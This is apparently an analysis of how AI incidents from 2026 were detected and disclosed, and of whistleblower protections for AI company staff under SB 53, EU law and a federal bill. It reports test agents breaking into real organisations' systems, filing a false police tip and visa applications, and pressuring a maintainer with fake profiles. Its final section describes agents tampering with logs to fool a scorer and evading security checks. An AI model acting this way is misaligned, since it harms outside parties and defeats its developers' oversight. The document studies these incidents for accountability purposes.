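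At least two of the three affected organisations did not detect the intrusions themselves. CyberScoop reports that two had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic told the organisations in the week of its announcement. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that none of them had noticed and that Anthropic had not yet reached one of them when it made the announcement, which would mean the public heard about that intrusion before the victim did.

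It is also unclear whether anyone involved in the tests noticed something earlier. On 10 August, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, an outside company involved in the tests, had seen unusual activity before 23 July. Casar's office said in a follow-up letter that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. The office repeated it and asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If someone saw and recognised the traffic in April, the detection lag was much shorter than three months and the notification lag was much longer.

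Other disclosures followed within weeks. Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, so this information did not depend on a company report. An earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer.

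### The false tip and the visa applications

Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests, but its models also caused problems in other work. On 18 July, a few days before the review began, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the street named on the page. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out.

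Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, who had not known that an AI model was involved. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and they found no sign of unauthorised access to their computers. But they called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic also informed the White House.

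This incident would have been hard to catch by checking whether the model had obeyed its instructions. Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, type in personal details or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out filling in and sending forms. A monitor looking for forbidden actions might have treated the tip as an ordinary form submission, though a person reading it would probably have seen the problem at once.

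The 20 visa applications that prompted the White House statement came from another Anthropic model in May and August. It was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The applications were incomplete and the State Department processed none of them, according to Hoefer.

Hoefer's account gives the months of the applications but not when Anthropic discovered them, so it is impossible to separate the delay before discovery from the delay between discovery and disclosure. The public learned of the May applications in October, at least four months later. The model made the same kind of mistake again in August, which suggests that in May nobody had noticed the problem or fixed its cause. Early detection would have been useful even though the first applications did no serious harm.

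An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health data portal. OpenAI apologised in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026), which describes the incident as the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

### Where the time went

The table compares the cases. A dash marks an entry that the comparison does not use.

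| Case | Date of event (2026) | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it told the party affected | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Less than a day |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | The developer, for at least two | Late July | Late July; accounts conflict over one organisation | About 3–4 months for the earliest | About a week at most, for those told |
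| Anthropic model, false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | The developer; a police filter had marked the tip as spam | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic model, visa applications | May and August | The developer reported them | – | By 9 October | – | – |
| Mythos 5 agents, UK test | By 4 August | A government evaluator disclosed it | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | June | – | – | Public apology in September | – | – |
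| Google's Gemini, intrusions | May | – | – | – | – | – |

SBS News, the Straits Times and the Indian Express have reported on the Medicare and Gemini cases.

Where both delays are known, detection took much longer than notification. In the Philadelphia case, detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police. Notification took the other nine, so New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the call forward by only six days, even if the law had covered the event. If Anthropic had searched its transcripts every two weeks for contact with live websites, it could have told the police about two months earlier.

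Anthropic's delay came from not looking at the relevant records, but OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May and investigated an alert in June. They didn't tell the right people, or they judged that what they had seen wasn't serious enough to stop the test. A rule about who must be told of such a discovery and who can halt a test would have helped OpenAI more than further searching.

There is little evidence that developers kept quiet for long after they understood what had happened, but this depends on dates that come mostly from the developers. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that it had discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police could not check that date from their own records. A company that wants to look prompt has a reason to date its discovery from the end of an internal investigation, when it is certain, rather than from its first suspicion. OpenAI took less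 than a day to tell Hugging Face if its knowledge began on 20 July, but more than three weeks if it began with the alert of 27 June. The later date is fairer for judging notification, since in June the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face's servers, but it is of little use for judging how well OpenAI handled the danger.

The detection lags also cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. They leave out intrusions recorded in transcripts that nobody has read yet, so the known cases probably make detection look faster than it is. Anthropic's findings depended on a search that other developers may not have run, or may have run on only some of their tests.

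Victims did not reliably fill this gap. Hugging Face noticed an attack but could not identify who was behind it, and a spam filter stopped the Philadelphia tip without anyone learning where it had come from. GovAI recommends that reporting rules require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the developer running it, and that they specify which data developers must preserve. Both measures would help only victims who have already noticed something odd.

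### How often people catch what monitors miss

The best available figures on human detection come from ordinary cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Its general analysis covered hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft had dealt with, and an equal number from the company's other cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, and 13.7% of the incidents in the other services.

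The 38.3% covers incidents caught by "engineers and customers", and Chen and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two groups, so the share that employees caught is unknown. Customers may account for much of the total, particularly for poor answers from a model, which Chen and colleagues say users often identify and report. An engineer who reports a fault in a service she runs is doing her normal job, and is not usually contradicting her employer or taking any personal risk.

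The kind of incident also affects whether it gets reported. Of a smaller set of severe cases that Chen and colleagues classified by hand, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were invalid outputs, including failures of content filters. Customers have good reason to complain when a service stops working. But when a test agent gets onto someone else's server, there is no customer to complain, and the server's owner may never notice.

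The comparison between new and established services is more useful than the 38.3% on its own. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. Their monitoring was also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with about 74 in the other services. Sidhu and colleagues take the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated coverage. If that is right, people matter most while a technology is new, and the share of incidents they report should fall as monitoring improves. Tests of autonomous agents are newer than the services in the study, so their monitors may well have larger gaps.

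In the generative AI services, 6.6% of the incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those that monitors reported. In the other services, people had the higher rate, at 4.8% compared with 3.8% for monitors. This is some evidence against the worry that reports from people would overwhelm a safety team with false alarms, though a customer's complaint about an outage is easier to verify than an engineer's suspicion about a model.

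Human reports also had drawbacks. Of the generative AI incidents that people detected at Microsoft, 14.3% had to be moved to another team, whereas 90.7% of those that monitors detected went to the right team first. Engineers also resolved incidents from monitors faster, partly because the alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide. OpenAI may have had a similar problem, because its team's observation in May was correct but did not reach the people who later needed it.

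All the data come from Microsoft. Chen and colleagues note that the company's tools fix some problems before customers notice them, so other providers could see a different mix. The study supports having people as well as monitors watch a new system. It cannot show how many dangerous events employees at an AI laboratory would notice, or how many of those they would report.

### Why employees' warnings are hard to count

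According to GovAI's brief, the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. The brief does not list employees who disclosed an incident. The closest thing to an employee warning in the published accounts is the observation by OpenAI's internal team in late May. OpenAI's summary mentions it in one sentence and does not make clear whether anyone on the team raised an alarm or treated the behaviour as a curiosity.

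Employees may still have raised concerns internally, but the public record tends to miss such warnings whether or not they work. If an engineer tells her manager that a test network is open and gets the test stopped, she has prevented an incident, and the company will usually have nothing to announce. If the manager ignores her and an agent breaks out, the incident may become public, but the company writes the account of it and has good reason to leave out her warning.

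An outside review fills this gap only if it covers what people did as well as what the models did. OpenAI describes the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, as an assessment of model behaviour, and OpenAI itself is reviewing how its staff handled the early signals. In Anthropic's case, Casar's office asked who had seen unusual traffic, which a transcript of a model's actions cannot show.

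Disclosures outside the company are no easier to count. A regulator that receives a confidential report may not confirm that the report exists. If the regulator then asks the company about the incident and the company announces it, the announcement will look voluntary to outsiders. Some warnings leave hardly any record because an employee raised them in conversation or in a chat message that nobody logged as a safety concern.

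To work out how often insiders gave the first warning, an investigator would need internal messages, records of test decisions and staff interviews, including for tests that never led to an incident. Some of this material may come out through legal proceedings. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has also sued OpenAI over the breach. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

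## How AI company employees can raise concerns

An employee who sees a danger at an AI company can report it to the company, to a government body, or to someone outside both, such as a journalist or a safety organisation. SB 53 protects many reports to the company and to government, but it does not explicitly protect disclosure to anyone else. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in a dispute involving their contacts with outside safety researchers.

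### The internal channel under SB 53

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to have an internal process through which certain employees can report dangers anonymously. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds for that category, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Other companies may have crossed the computing threshold without announcing it.

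If the engineer who found the 3 March login works for such a company, she should already know that the process exists, because the employer must tell its staff about their rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists workplace notices, information for new hires and remote staff, and a yearly written notice that employees must acknowledge.

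The engineer then has to work out whether she may use the process. SB 53 opens it to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court may have to interpret this definition. A broad reading includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, since a theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading could include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. It would probably exclude the engineer, who was investigating a slow test.

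According to the summary at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a covered employee can report if she believes in good faith that her information shows either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. A single login to a supplier's server falls far short of a catastrophic risk. The engineer would have a better case if her company had promised in its published safety framework to keep test networks closed, because a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework.

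After an employee reports a concern, the company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. If she reported anonymously, the company needs a system that can carry messages in both directions. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

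LawAI regards the quarterly report as the most important feature, because directors might otherwise hear about a concern only from the managers it criticises. If three monthly updates in a row contain no progress, the employee has good reason to go to a regulator, though SB 53 lets her choose an external channel from the start.

The law requires a "reasonable" process but leaves most of its design to the company, including who runs it. Reports could therefore go to an in-house lawyer, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whose own decision prompted the report. The law also does not prohibit the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. LawAI expects that companies will often succeed, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, because that leaves fewer possible reporters.

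An employee needs only an honest, good-faith belief to use the internal process. For SB 53 to protect her from retaliation, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, so there must also be facts that would lead a reasonable person to the same view. An employee who honestly misreads a log could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her.

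Even a report that reaches a company's executives may change nothing. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face breach mentions what an internal team saw in late May, but there seem to have been more explicit warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats that relays New York Times reporting. According to that reporting, two employees told executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter.

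If this account is right, the two employees identified the weakness before the incident and told people who could have fixed it. A quarterly report to the board might have helped, because directors could have asked why the release date took priority. But SB 53 only requires the company to pass a concern on and to tell the employee who raised it what it has done, which may be nothing.

### What companies' own policies add

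OpenAI has published more about its internal channel than most of its competitors. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let staff go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an "Integrity Line", introduced in April 2024, that accepts anonymous reports. The company also tells employees that they have the right to report to government agencies, including California's Attorney General and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

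OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns and invites employees to report conduct even if they are unsure that it counts as misconduct. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called it the most comprehensive policy among frontier AI companies in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had reviewed the older version and sent OpenAI its criticisms, so it was partly judging how far OpenAI had followed AIWI's advice.

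Other companies have been less open. In Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, OpenAI linked to its public policy, while Anthropic answered that it had a policy but did not publish it. Anthropic has since changed its approach, at least in part. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI's update followed "similar steps from Anthropic". Google DeepMind also took part in the survey, which shows no answers from Meta or Microsoft.

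The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of companies listed on US stock exchanges, including Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft, to have a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting. A company can use the same procedure for concerns about a dangerous model, but the Act does not require this, and a compliance officer used to investigating expense fraud may not know what to do with a log of an AI agent's network traffic.

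The text of a policy is also weak evidence of whether staff use it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. Figures on how many reports companies receive, how many they uphold and how long they take to handle them would help to test this. SB 53 requires companies to give summaries to directors, but not to publish any of these figures. Published figures would still be ambiguous, since a year without reports could mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody dared to use the channel.

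### Reporting to government in California

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a concern to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. These protections apply at every frontier developer, including those too small to be required to have an anonymous reporting process.

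California only recently began protecting employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers only violations of the law, but it protects every employee and lets them report to any government or law enforcement agency. An engineer outside the safety team can therefore report a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a critical safety incident. The engineer might also argue that an AI agent's login to a supplier's server broke computer misuse laws, though it is uncertain how those laws apply when no person intended the intrusion.

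A warning about a lawful danger has to meet the threshold of catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short, as would a model that killed hundreds of people in separate events. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs a model to carry out, however large. New York's existing whistleblower law covers danger to even one person.

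Luskin (2025) criticises this threshold most sharply in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, arguing that employees will struggle to prove such a risk and that companies will litigate every qualification in the definition. LawAI, however, considers the standard of belief favourable to whistleblowers and consistent with earlier Californian law. The two judgments are compatible because "reasonable cause" is an ordinary standard, but it is hard to meet when the belief concerns a number of deaths that nobody can estimate.

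It is also not entirely clear who counts as a recipient, because SB 53 does not define "federal authority". According to both analyses, the term may not include members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it is not on SB 53's list of recipients for employees' warnings of catastrophic risk. Employees can still report a violation of the law to the Office because it is a government agency. Neither the Attorney General nor the Office has to guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to employees who contact it.

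The California Attorney General is a more promising recipient for employee reports than SB 53 alone would suggest. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). LawAI worried that the office had no clear mandate to act against a danger that broke no law, but the suit shows that the office is willing to use older and broader laws against unsafe testing. No court has yet tested the claims, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

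### The cost of retaliation

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections. For a large frontier developer, that fine is less than 0.002% of annual revenue and one hundredth of the maximum penalty for failing to report an incident.

A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat to the company. Once she shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a court for an order that stops the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force even if the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

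LawAI and Luskin disagree about what else she could recover. LawAI expects she would be entitled to damages. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and predicts more litigation over what relief is available. Luskin also notes that the law allows arbitration agreements, so a company could try to move the dispute out of court and out of public view. California's courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and Luskin thinks this may be easier for some AI workers than suing under SB 53.

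### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53's protections apply only to employees. This is a large gap because AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and for other safety evaluations. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to risk losing her contract before she knew whether the law protected her.

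LawAI notes that SB 53 also does not protect outside evaluation companies from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. A developer can stop giving work to an evaluator that reports it, and other developers may then avoid that evaluator. Evaluators may see an agent misbehave before anyone at the developer does, as an outside company could have in Anthropic's tests, so their silence could be harmful.

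Contractors can also report concerns under OpenAI's policy, but less directly. OpenAI asks members of its "extended workforce" to report a concern to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate". This is sensible for ordinary workplace complaints, but it means that the first person to judge a safety concern may work for a company that depends on OpenAI's business.

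### The European Union

EU law protects a much wider group of people. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states put into effect through national laws, covers employees, self-employed contractors, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants. Unlike SB 53, it also protects family members, which LawAI considers an important difference in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

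From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true when she reports it. She can use her employer's internal channel or go straight to a public authority. Since November 2025, people have also been able to use the European AI Office's online tool to report suspected infringements by providers of general-purpose models, anonymously if they wish.

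The Directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 has no such provision. However, the EU's rules are narrower than California's in one respect, because they protect reports of breaches of EU law, and an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule may not be protected.

Staff in Paris or Dublin benefit most from these rules. An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool to report that her employer had broken the AI Act, but the Directive would probably not protect her if the company then fired her.

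### The federal bill

No US federal statute protects AI whistleblowers as a group. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation.

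A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, such as a foreign entity, steal or acquire AI technology. A violation includes a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The bill therefore covers employees who warn about a danger that breaks no law, and unlike SB 53, it doesn't require the risk to be catastrophic. Luskin adds that the bill would void arbitration agreements. It seems meant to cover reports like those about the open weights theft and the ignored warning about monitoring.

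In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but the bill was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Grassley will no longer decide what the Senate Judiciary Committee takes up. This should be less of an obstacle for the bill than for most Republican bills because it has bipartisan support.

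The table compares the protections.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they may report | Belief required | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal process | Covered employees of large frontier developers | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Good faith | The company, anonymously |
| SB 53, protection from retaliation | Covered employees of all frontier developers | The same | Reasonable cause | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues |
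| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of the law | Reasonable cause | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU law | Reasonable grounds | The company, public authorities; the public in some cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations and neglected dangers | Reasonable belief | Federal authorities, members of Congress, superiors, colleagues who can investigate |

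### OpenAI's exit agreements and earlier dismissals

A company can also discourage disclosure through contracts. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that one researcher refused even though he had nearly $2 million at stake. They write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection.

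In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements and enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Grassley (2024) raised the matter in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 August. According to CapEdge, Altman then said that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but it still allows agreements not to speak to the press.

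Dismissals are harder to judge than contracts because the two sides usually disagree about the reason. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed a researcher over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, present the case as part of a pattern but acknowledge that almost nobody could prove retaliation. The timing raises suspicion but is consistent with either account. SB 53 had taken effect by then,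 but it protects a concern about child safety only if the concern involves a violation of the law or meets the threshold of catastrophic risk.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed around 1 October all worked on safety. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and one of them was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's part of the investigation. The third managed programmes for the safety team.

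All three had also argued that OpenAI should preserve its ability to monitor models' written reasoning. During the summer, some people at AI companies discussed new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that one of the three wrote a proposal against such designs and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with an outside researcher, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. That researcher was then at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs.

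On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company dismissed all three.

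OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They denied that the decision was about "raising safety concerns or speaking out" and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

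The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. They received no written explanation, and each remembers a different spoken one:

- The contact for METR was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job.
- The author of the proposal was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
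- The programme manager was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. This is hard to reconcile with what the METR contact says he heard, unless the company had several reasons and told him only one.

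On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It later announced that it had run a pilot with staff from METR and Redwood inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

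Critics in Congress treated the case as retaliation from the start. Representative Greg Casar reacted to the first reports by saying, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November.

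The public evidence does not settle those questions. If the messages contained details of Astra's design, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to act, because such designs are among its most valuable secrets. If they contained only the logs and arguments that the researchers had permission to discuss, the stated reason looks like a pretext. Disappearing messages make this harder for either side to establish, because they may have removed evidence of a leak or evidence that there was none. The outside researcher denies passing confidential information to The Information.

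A dismissal may discourage other staff from speaking freely even if it was justified. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary sharply critical of OpenAI, thezvi allows that the company might have had grounds but still expects employees to speak less freely. So far the evidence that they do comes mainly from the dismissed researchers, who say former colleagues have told them so. An employee who does not know which act led to a dismissal has to avoid everything that might have, including conversations the company wants her to have.

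### Why a safety organisation is not a regulator

METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, which neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists as recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who sends evidence of a catastrophic risk to METR instead of the Attorney General could therefore lose SB 53's protection, however strong the evidence is. Her employer could then treat the message as a breach of confidentiality.

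Lawmakers make this distinction because a regulator can demand documents, order or seek changes, and be held to account by a court or legislature for how it uses what it learns. A private organisation can do little more than advise or publish, and if it passes a trade secret to a competitor, the damage is permanent. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes a similar distinction. It gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to someone who gives it to a nonprofit.

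However, private organisations often have the expertise needed to assess a concern. METR and Redwood could interpret the logs of the Hugging Face breach, and LawAI warns that California's agencies still need access to specialists who can evaluate such evidence. An employee who is unsure whether a model's behaviour is dangerous may want an expert's opinion before she accuses her employer, but the law does not protect this consultation.

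The researchers may still have made protected disclosures of their own. They had raised their concerns with people in authority at OpenAI, and SB 53 covers such reports if they concern a catastrophic risk and rest on reasonable cause. A court would have to decide whether a design that makes a model harder to monitor is a "specific and substantial danger" or only removes a safeguard against one. It would also have to decide whether raising those concerns contributed to the dismissals. The researchers' messages to outsiders would matter mostly because OpenAI could cite them in its defence.

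A company can reduce the risk of speaking to outsiders by giving staff written permission to talk to particular ones. In October Anthropic announced that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in certain categories. One of these is model architectures, the subject that OpenAI suspected its researchers of discussing. The company can withdraw the permission, but employees at least know before they send a message which topics could get them fired.

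## How the two kinds of report depend on each other

When the law requires a company to report an incident, failing to report it is a violation, and employees who report violations are protected. Without that duty, an employee who knows about the same incident has much less protection. The duty also depends on employees, because a regulator that receives no reports cannot tell whether a company had no incidents or concealed them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while giving government bodies the power to verify it. Employees are one of the few means the state has to verify incident reports.

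### How a duty to report protects employees

Suppose the agent in the invented 3 March incident had not only copied a file but also switched off a cooling pump while on the supplier's server, and a technician had burned his hand restarting it. If the agent runs on a frontier model, this is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and therefore a critical safety incident under SB 53. If the company discovered it on 24 March, when the engineer read the log, SB 53 requires the company to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by 8 April.

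The engineer is probably not a "covered employee", but section 1102.5 of the Labor Code still protects her if she reports this violation to a government agency, and the enacted text on AGORA expressly preserves that right. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company did not report the incident, not proof. LawAI points out that by reporting the failure she also reports the incident. The company's duty to report therefore lets her pass on information that she might otherwise have to keep to herself.

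Her position is weaker on 1 April, because the company still has a week left to report and has not yet violated anything. She could use the state's online portal, which accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, and an incident is not necessarily a violation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has only 24 hours to report it, so she would not have to wait long. LawAI expects that employees can usually rely on the 24-hour rule only after some harm has happened and more is imminent.

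The employee also has to guess whether the company has reported the incident, since the public cannot see the reports. According to LawAI, a useful side effect is that companies that have reported an urgent incident have a reason to tell their staff, to prevent unnecessary complaints to the Attorney General.

Suppose the technician had not been hurt. The company would have no duty to report, so its silence would not be a violation. To get SB 53's protection, the engineer would have to be a covered employee warning of a catastrophic risk. She would have the same evidence about the agent, but she would lose her clearest ground for protection.

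Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, object that the heaviest responsibility for reporting falls on the wrong people. Companies mostly have to report harm after it has happened, while reporting a specific danger beforehand falls to employees, who may lose their jobs for it. Large developers also send the state regular risk summaries, but these can leave out the particular danger that worries an engineer.

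Outside evaluators could share this burden, but legislators cut their protection from the bill at the last minute, according to Ganz and Koch. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection.

### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much depends on the reporting threshold. Shortly after OpenAI announced the breach, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared it with the definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois and New York use California's definition, so the analysis applies in all three states.

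Three of the definition's four clauses are easy to rule out. The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require a death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The clause on catastrophic harm covers this kind of conduct, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

That leaves the clause on deceiving the developer, which has several conditions, all of which must hold.

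One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this had happened, because the agents might have used every available means of solving the task without trying to hide anything. Evidence published since then makes deception more likely. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the test's scorer accept their cheating. The investigators also found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that used a forged access token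 in June to obtain administrator credentials.

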